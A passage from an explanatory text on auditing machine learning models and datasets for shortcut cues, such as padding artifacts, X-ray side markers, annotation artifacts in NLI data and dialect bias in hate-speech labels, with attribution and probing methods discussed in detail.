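The network also relied on a misleading cue. It accepts only square images, so the developers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this produced plain strips of sky at the top and bottom, which the network had learned to treat as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. They found it with SpRAy, because the maps for aeroplanes had unusually large eigengaps. Filling the strips with random noise lowered the aeroplane score sharply, while filling them with sky blue lowered it much less. The remedy is to change the padding, since the strips came from it and not from the labels or the choice of photographs.

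Comparing a model's accuracy with and without a suspected cue, instead of using maps, can wrongly suggest that the model relies on the cue. The Fisher vector classifier and the network both recognised horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles, but the maps show that only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles. Pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, a view the network recognised easily.

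A map can show which cue a classifier uses, but the auditor still has to decide whether that cue is misleading. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water beneath them. This usually works because most boats are on water, but the classifier labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

### The husky and the wolf

The best-known example of a background cue is a model that tells wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, built this fault in deliberately. They trained the model on just 20 correctly labelled pictures, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention this example alongside their own discovery without saying that the fault was deliberate.

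To test whether people would notice, the researchers showed ten of the model's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The model was right about eight pictures and wrong about a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten pictures.

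| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The result supports showing explanations to auditors, but it comes from an easy case. Snow is large, familiar and simple to name, and nearly half of the students had suspected it without help. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. When planted cues were less obvious, attribution maps have often failed to alert people who did not already know what to look for.

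### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what they learned.

The problem began when the groups took their positive and negative X-rays from separate collections. The positive X-rays came from a public collection of 408 images of 262 patients, taken from figures in scientific articles and from websites. The negative X-rays came from a collection of 112,120 images of 30,805 patients at a single American hospital. Any feature that distinguished the two collections therefore distinguished the labels equally well.

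DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset in which the positive and negative X-rays all came from the Valencia region of Spain. The negative images came from a collection of 96,270 X-rays from one hospital, and the positive images came from a collection of 1,596 X-rays taken at several hospitals over a different period.

Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on X-rays from their own sources and badly on the first dataset, even though all the Spanish images came from one region.

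DeGrave and colleagues tested several other possible causes of the fall in performance. Simpler models generalised no better, so the size of the network did not explain the fall. The label might also have meant different things in the two datasets. Patients in the Spanish data were labelled positive because of a laboratory test, even if their lungs looked normal, whereas X-rays printed in medical articles were more likely to show visible disease. The researchers therefore redefined "positive" in the Spanish data to require that a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap in performance remained, which suggests that it came from how the images were collected rather than how the label was defined.

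#### What the explanations showed

To see what the networks relied on, the researchers first made attribution maps with a method called expected gradients. It extends integrated gradients, which follows a path from one baseline image to the real one. A single baseline is an arbitrary choice, so expected gradients averages over many:

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

Here x is the X-ray, xᵢ is one of its pixels and f is the network's output. The baseline x′ is a randomly drawn training X-ray without COVID-19, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how far along the path to measure. A pixel scores high if its difference from the same pixel in negative X-rays pushed the output towards "COVID-19".

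Some maps highlighted the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 appear. Many also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the sources. Others highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, or arrows that appeared only in the images from articles and websites. Radiologists do not routinely use these last four features to assess the disease.

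A map can show that the edge of an X-ray matters, but not which feature of the edge matters. DeGrave and colleagues therefore also used a CycleGAN, a pair of networks in which one learns to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the other learns the reverse. Training also requires that an image sent through both networks comes back nearly unchanged, which discourages needless alterations. Comparing an X-ray before and after conversion shows which features distinguish the two groups. The CycleGAN changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as real disease would, but it also changed the side markers and the brightness of the borders.

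Each CycleGAN took about a week to train on one graphics processor, compared with about five hours for a classifier. A CycleGAN learns how the two groups of images differ, but a given classifier may not use those differences. To check this, the researchers ran the converted X-rays through their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class.

They then tested individual cues by editing images. Swapping the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray lowered the predicted odds of COVID-19 about 280-fold for the positive image and raised them about a million-fold for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive X-rays, raised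 the odds about 700-fold.

Random patches are a useful control for audits that paste suspected cues into images, because pasting in a patch can change a model's predictions whatever the patch contains.

#### Why testing at another hospital was not enough

A model that relies on a misleading cue can still do well at a new hospital if the cue is present there too, although developers often treat such results as proof that the model has learned the disease. For example, if men make up a larger share of COVID-19 patients than of other patients at both hospitals, a network that can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray could score better than chance at both without detecting any disease.

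DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could predict sex at hospitals they had not been trained on. The networks could also predict whether the X-ray beam had entered through the patient's front or back. This shows that networks can detect these cues, but not that the COVID-19 classifiers used them. The evidence about posture is stronger, because moving the shoulders changed a classifier's output and the same difference in position appeared in both datasets. If half of the performance came from cues that failed at other hospitals, and part of the rest came from cues like posture, then less than half came from signs of disease.

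Most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them, according to *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues. The review covered 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 of them in detail.

Auditors can find some misleading cues without attribution maps. If a dataset records the hospital, scanner and patient position for each image, an auditor can count how often each value occurs with each label, and tools such as G-AUDIT can rank these attributes as possible shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues ask for routine publication of such records. In the first COVID-19 dataset, a table of sources against labels would have shown that the two were linked before anyone trained a model. Auditors need attribution maps and altered images to find cues that nobody recorded, such as the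 style of a letter marked on the image.

### Finding cues inside the network

SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it works best when a cue always appears in the same place. It is less suited to a cue like a ruler, which can lie anywhere in a picture. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by also searching the network's inner layers. Its method extends Reveal2Revise, a 2023 framework with four steps: reveal a suspicious cue, model how the network represents it, revise the network, and evaluate it again. The extension concentrates on finding cues and marking the images that contain them, so that developers can correct the model and test it afterwards.

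The researchers used four medical datasets, containing 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, 10,662 images from inside the digestive tract, 28,878 chest X-rays and 21,837 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Some misleading cues were already in the data. In the skin dataset, colourful band-aids appeared only beside ordinary moles. In the X-rays, patients with an enlarged heart had pacemakers more often than healthy patients did. The researchers also added other cues, such as a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view in 20% of the melanoma pictures.

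#### Outlying images and outlying concepts

Layer-wise relevance propagation can score how much each neuron in a layer contributed to the prediction for each image, which gives a table with one row per image and one column per neuron. An auditor can compare the rows to group images that the network classifies in a similar way, and an outlying group may share a cue. Neurons that contribute to the same predictions can be grouped by comparing the columns. If each neuron stands for a concept, an outlying group of neurons may represent a cue, which the auditor can look for in the images where those neurons contributed most.

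For melanoma, standard attribution maps were enough to group the pictures with black circles, which always surround the lesion. Pictures with rulers grouped together only when the researchers compared rows from an inner layer. Comparing columns revealed neurons that responded to rulers and others that responded to a bluish tint. For ordinary moles, both comparisons revealed the band-aids.

Neither comparison always works. When the researchers brightened 10% of the X-rays of enlarged hearts, comparing rows clearly revealed the altered images, but comparing neurons did not. Extra brightness is hard to recognise in a handful of example pictures.

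In the electrocardiogram experiment, Pahde and colleagues added static to the first second of one channel in half of the recordings from patients with a thickened heart muscle. These recordings formed a clear group, but it was too large to look unusual. Comparing neurons did reveal the static, as did a method that describes each class by a few typical patterns, one of which covered half of the recordings. An auditor who inspects only small, odd groups can therefore miss the most common shortcut. Auditors can also mistake a rare but medically valid sign for a shortcut, because it may form an outlying group too, and it usually takes a specialist to tell the difference.

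The same recordings show why overall accuracy is an unreliable way to detect a misleading cue. When the researchers added the static to every test recording, accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, because the dataset covers 23 heart conditions and the static affected mainly one of them. But among patients without a thickened heart muscle, the share wrongly diagnosed with it rose from 0% to 43%. With the black circle in every skin picture, both measures worsened sharply. One network's accuracy fell from 87% to 28%, and its false positive rate for melanoma rose from 2% to 85%.

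#### From a few examples to every affected image

Once an auditor has a few images with a cue, a concept activation vector can help find the rest. If v is this direction and a(x) the layer's activations for image x, the image's score for the cue is

s(x) = v · a(x)

The auditor sorts the images by this score and inspects the top-ranked ones not yet marked as containing the cue. After correcting the marks, the auditor recomputes the direction and repeats the process until no new cases turn up.

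Pahde and colleagues used average precision to measure how well such rankings put affected images first. If three images contain a cue and the ranking puts them in places 1, 2 and 4, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.92. A perfect ranking scores 1. They compared the direction with the best single neuron in the same layer. The table gives results for one layer in each of two older networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and one newer network, a vision transformer.

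| Cue | VGG16: direction | VGG16: neuron | ResNet50: direction | ResNet50: neuron | Transformer: direction | Transformer: neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Ruler | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Pacemaker | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

The direction usually ranks images better than a single neuron does because a network often represents one concept with many neurons and uses one neuron for several concepts. In the last block of ResNet50, however, a single neuron ranked pacemakers better than the direction did, at 0.95 against 0.77. The score also depends on the layer. In VGG16, the direction for pacemakers scored 0.16 in an early layer and 0.87 in the later one shown above. An auditor should therefore compare several layers on images already known to contain the cue.

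These scores are probably better than an auditor would get at the start of a search, because the researchers computed the directions from existing annotations of the cues. But the ranking also found rulers and pacemakers that the earlier annotators had missed, in some of the highest-scoring images that were supposed to be free of them.

A direction has drawbacks that a map does not. It needs example images, which come from a grouping method or the auditor's suspicions. If they are badly chosen, the direction will represent something other than the cue. A direction may also mix the cue with a legitimate feature. Pahde and colleagues warn that a network's representation of the colours typical of a lesion can be entangled with natural variation in skin tone. An auditor who used such a direction to mark suspicious images might pick out patients with a certain skin colour.

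A developer who can name a cue may still not know where it is in the image. The researchers converted their directions back into maps and compared these with the true positions of the planted cues. For a timestamp planted in the digestive-tract images, the best maps overlapped well with its position, scoring 0.68 out of a perfect 1. For the black circle, the best score was 0.16, because the networks had learned only its border and the researchers had counted the whole dark area. A developer who used the map to mask the circle would have left most of it in the picture.

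### When a cue records someone's judgement

Some medical cues, unlike the horse tags and X-ray markers, are related to what the image shows. Patients receive pacemakers because of heart problems, so a pacemaker is evidence about a patient's heart, even though it does not make the heart larger. Whether a model should use this cue depends on the model's purpose. A tool meant to find enlarged hearts in undiagnosed patients will get little help from pacemakers and may miss patients who do not have one.

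The ink marks that dermatologists draw on skin are harder to classify, because they can reflect a doctor's suspicion. If the label came from a later laboratory examination of the tissue, a link between ink and melanoma is collection bias, since doctors marked the lesions that were more likely to be dangerous. If the label is the opinion of the doctor who drew the mark, or of an annotator who could see it, the suspicion may have decided the label. An auditor cannot distinguish these cases using a saliency map or concept direction. The auditor has to find out where the diagnoses came from and, if they rest on opinion, have specialists relabel a sample of the marked lesions with the ink hidden.

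## Finding annotators' habits and prejudices in text labels

Before computing any explanations, an auditor can run a partial-input probe on a text dataset by hiding part of each input and training a model on the rest. If the hidden part is essential to the task, the model should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the visible part contains cues that predict the label, and the auditor can investigate how they got there.

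### Answering without the first sentence

Natural language inference is the task of judging how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if the premise does neither. The hypothesis "A man is asleep" could have any of the three labels, depending on the premise. A model that sees only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than one that always gives the most common label.

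SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for natural language inference, contain about 550,000 and 425,000 pairs. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports on a simple classifier trained on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test labels right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it got 53.9%, compared with 35.4%.

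In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same probe with a neural network on ten datasets. On six of them, the network was more accurate than a baseline that always guesses the most common label. The table gives some of their results.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
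| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SciTail | Exam answers, which people then judged | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences, which people then judged | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| SPR | Templates filled from an older dataset | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| DPR | Software replaced a pronoun with a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The biggest relative gains are on the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote. But the probe also beat the best published system that had seen both sentences (80.6%) on SPR. One of SPR's hypotheses is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", which a reader can probably answer from knowing what judges do. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such world knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language. In another dataset, software made some of the "not entailed" examples by swapping in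 a wrong word, which left ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". A model can spot these without the premise, but no annotator's habit produced them. So a high score on the probe is a reason to look at the data, but the auditor still has to find out where the cue came from.

### The words and the habits behind them

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed each word's pointwise mutual information with each label:

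PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

The value is positive if the word and the label occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose a word appears in 100 hypotheses, and 90 of those are labelled as contradictions, compared with a third of all hypotheses. The ratio inside the logarithm is then 0.90 / 0.33, or about 2.7.

Rare words cause false alarms, because a word that appears only three times, always in contradictions, looks like a perfect predictor. To correct for this, the researchers added 100 to every count. This lowers the rare word's share of contradictions from 100% to 34% (103 out of 303), barely above chance. A word that appears 3,000 times, always in contradictions, still has a share of 94%.

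The words that stood out suggest how the workers saved time. Negating a sentence is a quick way to contradict it, and "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are all associated with contradiction. So is "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photo caption. "Cat" also ranks high, probably because many of the captions described dogs. For neutral hypotheses, workers added details that the premise leaves open, such as "tall" or "sad", or gave a reason for what was happening. For entailment, they made the premise vaguer, turning a dog into an "animal" or a guitar into an "instrument".

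Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines gave an example premise about two dogs running through a field. The entailed hypothesis mentioned "animals outdoors", and the neutral one added that the dogs were running "to catch a stick". In the finished dataset, entailed hypotheses often use similarly general terms, and neutral ones often add a purpose. Anyone auditing labels should ask for the annotation guidelines, including the examples.

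Hypothesis length was another cue in SNLI. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. The five words most typical of contradictions each appeared in at most 3.2% of contradictions, so the probe's 67% comes from many weak cues, and deleting "nobody" from the dataset would hardly change it.

This probe cannot detect artifacts that lie in the relation between the two sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the three labels are equally common, about 96% of hypotheses that use only premise words are entailments. A model that sees both sentences can learn this cue, but the probe sees only the hypothesis.

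### What the probe implies for the labels

Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their probe got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that the models rely heavily on artifacts, but wrong labels may also explain part of the drop. The probe predicts the label that similar hypotheses usually have, so a mislabelled pair is likely to end up in the hard set. This makes the hard set a sensible place to look for labelling errors.

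Relabelling would not remove the artifacts, because they can exist even if every label is correct. They come from how the examples are distributed, which is difficult to fix afterwards. If a developer deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a new artifact associated with those labels instead.

Changing how data is collected only partly solves the problem. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset for which people wrote examples over three rounds to fool existing models. Trained only on this dataset, a hypothesis-only model scored 51.0% on the first round's test set, 42.6% on the second and 41.5% on the third. These scores are lower than those on SNLI but still above the one-third expected from random guessing. The full model scored only 43.3% and 43.0% on the second and third rounds, so seeing the premise hardly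 helped. An auditor should therefore compare the hypothesis-only model's score with the full model's as well as with chance.

Newer models can still learn this pattern. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (a different Mathew from the one behind HateXplain), trained a pretrained network as a probe on SNLI's hypotheses and found "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" to be the strongest signs of contradiction. This is unsurprising, since crowd workers wrote these same sentences for the original dataset. But the paper gives the probe's accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in the results table. The lower figure fits the other results better, because a second model with 89.1% accuracy agreed with the probe on only 45.0% of pairs. If the probe had been right on 57.7% of the same pairs, both models would have been right, and therefore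 agreed, on at least 46.8% (57.7 + 89.1 − 100). The probe was probably poorly trained, since 45.8% is far below the accuracy a simple word counter achieved in 2018.

That second model came from product-of-experts training, which here gives less weight to training pairs on which the probe is confident. The training reduced agreement with the probe from 49.85% to 45.00% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. A model that was always right would agree with the probe exactly as often as the probe is right, so some agreement is expected even without reliance on artifacts.

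### Dialect and the label "offensive"

In a hate-speech dataset, where there is usually no second sentence to hide, an auditor can instead measure a property that should be irrelevant, such as dialect, and check whether the labels vary with it. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, did this for African-American English (AAE). They used a model that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in AAE. Other researchers had built the model from US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations.

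"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" (Sap et al., 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in a collection of 24,783 tweets, and at 0.35 with "abusive" in one of 99,996. In the smaller collection, its correlation with "hate speech" was slightly negative (−0.06).

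Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern, though their accuracy hid it. Among tweets that the annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of those in AAE and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the comparison dialect. For the larger collection and the label "abusive", the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would think that the first classifier worked better for AAE, because it agreed with the annotators on 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of tweets in white-aligned English.

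The researchers then ran the classifiers on tweets from outside the two collections, which needs no new labels and provides far more examples of the dialect. On a collection of 56 million tweets, both classifiers were more than twice as likely to call AAE tweets offensive or abusive. To check that the dialect estimates had not caused this result, the researchers also used 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. On these tweets, the classifier trained on the smaller collection gave "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for African-American authors and 13.5% for White authors.

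Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber describe the same kind of bias in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). They also cite evidence that common language-identification software is more likely to misclassify AAE as non-English. A project that keeps only "English" posts may therefore lose AAE posts before any annotator sees them.

These comparisons assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other. Sap and colleagues state this assumption and add that checking it would take a deep understanding of the norms around swearing. Without the assumption, the correlation could come from prejudiced annotators or from a real difference between the tweets, as in the two hypothetical worlds described earlier.

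### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on the annotators. They selected 1,351 tweets from the two collections and gathered five new judgements of each tweet in each of three conditions, with different workers in each. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat dialect as a sign of the author's race. A third group was told to consider the author's likely race. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

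| Question | Control | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

On the first question, both kinds of information produced a statistically significant drop. On the second, only the instruction about race did.

The tweets were the same in every condition, so the text alone did not determine the labels. Many annotators apparently judged AAE tweets by the standards of another dialect until someone told them what they were reading. However, the experiment does not show which labels were right. About 75% of the annotators described themselves as White, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. The comparison also covers only AAE tweets, so it does not show whether similar instructions would make annotators more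 lenient about tweets in general. Judgements by AAE speakers would be better evidence of what the tweets meant.

### Reading lists of influential words

As described earlier, Marchiori Manerba and Morini used explanation methods on the larger of these two collections and failed to find the dialect bias.

Removing spam and duplicates and merging "hateful" with "abusive" left 49,430 harmless and 23,764 abusive tweets. BERT reached a weighted F1 score of 93.6% on the test set. For each class, F1 combines the share of tweets assigned to the class that belong there with the share of the class's tweets that the model identifies. The weighted score averages the F1 scores, weighting each class by its size.

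The researchers then looked for dialect words at three levels. At the global level, the words with the highest average integrated-gradients scores for "abusive" included "gay", "lesbian", "queer" and "jew" as well as swear words. This revealed a possible bias against posts that mention certain groups rather than against a dialect. The third-highest word for "non-abusive" was "bitch", which also ranked high for "abusive". The researchers suggest either that the model had misjudged some abusive tweets or that AAE speakers often use the word in a friendly way. Readers can't tell from the list which explanation is right, because it shows the words without their tweets.

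Averaging can also rank rare words too high. A word that appears once with a score of 0.9 outranks one that appears 500 times with an average of 0.5, which may be why "portrait", "creativity" and "ska" ranked so high. A word ranking can also miss a model's response to a dialect, because the model can respond to many small features together, such as "gotta" or a dropped letter, without giving any one of them a high score.

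The subgroup level covered only the 74 test tweets that the researchers' dialect classifier rated at least 70% likely to be AAE. For these tweets, integrated gradients gave "em" and "gotta" modest scores for "abusive", between 0.26 and 0.28. The researchers also used SHAP on this subgroup, since they had found it too slow for the full test set, but it identified no further dialect words.

The last level was single tweets, including the three harmless ones the model had wrongly flagged. In a post teasing women about cutting their hair, SHAP gave weight to part of "ain't", a form typical of AAE. This is the most direct sign of dialect bias in the study, but it comes from one word in one tweet. Marchiori Manerba and Morini suggest that further work involve linguists and people who speak AAE every day.

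They defined a biased classifier as one that wrongly flags AAE posts more often than white-aligned ones. A list of words does not measure this, and the test set was too small to measure it directly. The classifier flagged three of nine harmless AAE tweets, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 70%. That range includes the 26.0% that Sap and colleagues found for the same collection.

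### Scoring identity terms chosen in advance

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied words that identify a race, gender or religion, such as "Muslim" or "she", in two large collections of online comments. They left out comments containing slurs, since a slur can be good evidence of toxicity. They asked whether explanations can detect biased predictions, help choose the fairest of several models, and reduce bias during training.

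#### Detecting biased predictions

To measure bias in a single prediction, the researchers replaced the identity term with terms for other groups and compared the outputs:

unfairness(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x′) |

Here f is the probability of the class the model chose for the original comment x, and each x′ is a version of the comment about another group. Suppose a model assigns a toxicity probability of 0.70 to a comment about Muslims, but 0.52 when the comment is about Christians and 0.58 when it is about Jews. The average of the last two is 0.55, so the unfairness is 0.15.

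They also recorded the score that each attribution method gave to the identity term. If a comment had several, they used the score furthest from zero. A method is useful for detection if high scores go with high unfairness, so they measured the correlation between the two. The table gives results for race with BERT, which they fine-tuned on the comments, and with Qwen3-4B, a language model that they only prompted.

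| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, size only | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Gradient, size only | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients, size only | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, with direction | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion hides a word and records how much the output changes. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to each of the hundreds of numbers that represent a word, then combine these sensitivities into one score. Taking the mean keeps the direction of the effect, but opposite values cancel, so 3 and −3 give 0. The "size only" versions in the table use the square root of the sum of squares, which gives 4.2 for the same two values. Wang and colleagues think the versions with direction do worse because they often get the direction wrong.

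The researchers call the best methods effective, which is reasonable for BERT. For Qwen3-4B, a correlation of 0.32 means the scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness. Occlusion also has a built-in advantage, because deleting an identity term is very similar to replacing it, and the researchers used replacement to define unfairness. An auditor with a list of identity terms can make the replacements and measure unfairness directly.

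The most faithful explanations were not the best at detecting bias. DecompX did best on the standard faithfulness test, which removes high-scoring words from BERT's input, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. Asking a language model to judge its own answers worked badly. Qwen3-4B flagged 86 of its 4,000 answers as influenced by bias, and those had lower average unfairness (0.07 percentage points) than the rest (2.59). Flagging the half with the highest gradient scores worked much better, with an average of 5.02 for the flagged answers and 0.09 for the rest.

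In a small test, annotators looked at explanations of 48 predictions and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with measured unfairness at 0.43 when they saw the size-only occlusion scores. The correlation was only 0.12 when they saw the explanations they found easiest to understand, which came from another method.

#### Choosing and training models

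Explanations were a poor way to choose between models. The researchers ranked several versions of each model by their average reliance on identity terms and compared the rankings with the models' unfairness on test data. No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of measuring unfairness on a few hundred other comments. The researchers suggest that training a model to be fairer also changes how its explanations work, which makes scores from different models hard to compare. An auditor could run into the same problem after relabelling some data and retraining the model, if they treat a lower score for a dialect word as proof of improvement.

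Explanations were more useful in training. The researchers added a penalty for relying on identity terms:

total loss = task loss + α · reliance on identity terms

A larger α makes the penalty stronger. In one experiment with BERT and integrated gradients, the gap between the model's miss rates for toxic comments about Black people and about white people fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But when the researchers tuned the penalty to reduce the gap in false alarms, that gap rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points. The penalty changes only how the model uses the labels, so any wrong labels remain in the dataset for the next developer.

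### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers used the scores. Marchiori Manerba and Morini read through word lists to see whether anything looked odd. Wang and colleagues chose which words to examine beforehand and compared the scores with a number for each comment. Thousands of such comparisons can reveal a weak but consistent relationship even if no word looks remarkable on a list.

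The word list does not have to be complete, though someone still has to decide that gender is worth checking. When Wang and colleagues cut their gender vocabulary from 222 words per gender to a handful of pronouns, detection worked almost as well.

The type of bias also matters. Identity terms also appeared on the word list for abusive tweets, so the two studies partly agree on this kind of cue. Dialect is harder because replacing one word does not turn an AAE sentence into standard English. The studies also used different methods and sample sizes, with 74 dialect tweets in one and thousands of comments in the other. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the two methods that missed the dialect bias, were also not among the best at detecting unfairness in the later study.

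Choosing the words in advance therefore probably explains much of the difference, but neither study isolates its effect. To do that, researchers could rewrite many AAE tweets in standard English, measure how the model's output changes, and check whether scores for a list of dialect features predict the change. Sap and colleagues give one such pair. Perspective, a public tool for detecting toxic comments, rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although the two mean the same in AAE.

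The more favourable results are also about models rather than annotators. Qwen3-4B had not been fine-tuned on the comments' labels, so its unfairness is no evidence about the people who assigned them. BERT had been fine-tuned on them, but some of its bias could have come from pretraining. An auditor of labels would still need the checks described earlier, such as training a simple model from scratch.

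### Words and positions that attribution methods favour

A word can also score highly because of the attribution method. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested six methods on data with nothing to learn. Each text was a random sequence of 20 items, such as full stops and commas, with a random label. They fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times each with different random seeds, and the models did no better than chance.

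For each text, the researchers noted which item received the highest score. A method without preferences would give the highest score to each of the 20 positions about 5% of the time. They measured departure from this on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. On the sequences of full stops and commas, a plain gradient method scored 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the first position. Integrated gradients scored only 0.11 and 0.16, but with ModernBERT it tended to give the highest score to full stops rather than commas. ModernBERT generally produced weaker position preferences and stronger word preferences than BERT.

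These preferences can mislead someone reading a word list. Marchiori Manerba and Morini had no way of knowing whether 0.28 was a high score for "gotta", because they did not know what the word would score if the labels had nothing to do with it. Kamp and colleagues do not propose a correction, but an auditor can adapt their design:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training set at random, leaving the texts unchanged.
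2. Train the same kind of model on the shuffled labels, using several random seeds.
3. For each word, count how often it receives the highest score in the test posts that contain it.
4. Subtract the average of these shares from the share found with the real labels.

In symbols, the result is

excess(w) = s(w) − s₀(w)

where s(w) is the word's share with the real labels and s₀(w) is its average share with shuffled labels. Suppose "gotta" has the highest score in 8% of its posts with the real labels, and in 5% to 10% of them across ten shuffled runs, with an average of 7%. The excess is one point, well within the variation between runs. If "ain't" has 20% with the real labels and the same range with shuffled ones, its excess of 13 points needs an explanation. Shares are safer to compare than raw scores, which may be much smaller in a model that has learned nothing.

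The correction is only approximate, because the words that an explanation method tends to score highly may change once the model has something to learn. It also cannot distinguish prejudice from sensible use of a word, since an ordinary insult will have a large excess too.

In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues tested explainability methods for position bias using models that recognised statements about causes with an F1 score above 98%. They put three statements together in all six orders, so that an unbiased method would pick each position a third of the time. With BERT, the methods tended to favour the last sentence, most clearly in texts without causal statements. An auditor of longer posts can likewise reorder the sentences and average each word's score over the orders.

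Comparing several explainability methods also helps identify biased ones. In all six comparisons of position on the random data, the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased. The same was true in four of the six comparisons of words. Standard faithfulness tests did not reveal the bias, because removing any single item barely changed the output of models that had learned nothing.

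## Tracing a model's errors to suspect training labels

Feature attribution identifies cues in the input. An auditor with a list of the model's mistakes can also use training-data attribution, which ranks labelled examples by how strongly they pushed the model towards each mistake. People can then recheck the highest-ranked labels first. For example, if annotators marked friendly greetings in a dialect as abusive, those greetings should rank high when the model wrongly flags a new one.

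### The influence score

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique that statisticians had developed in the 1970s and 1980s. It estimates how the loss on test example k would change if training example j counted slightly more:

influence(j, k) = −∇L(k)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(j)

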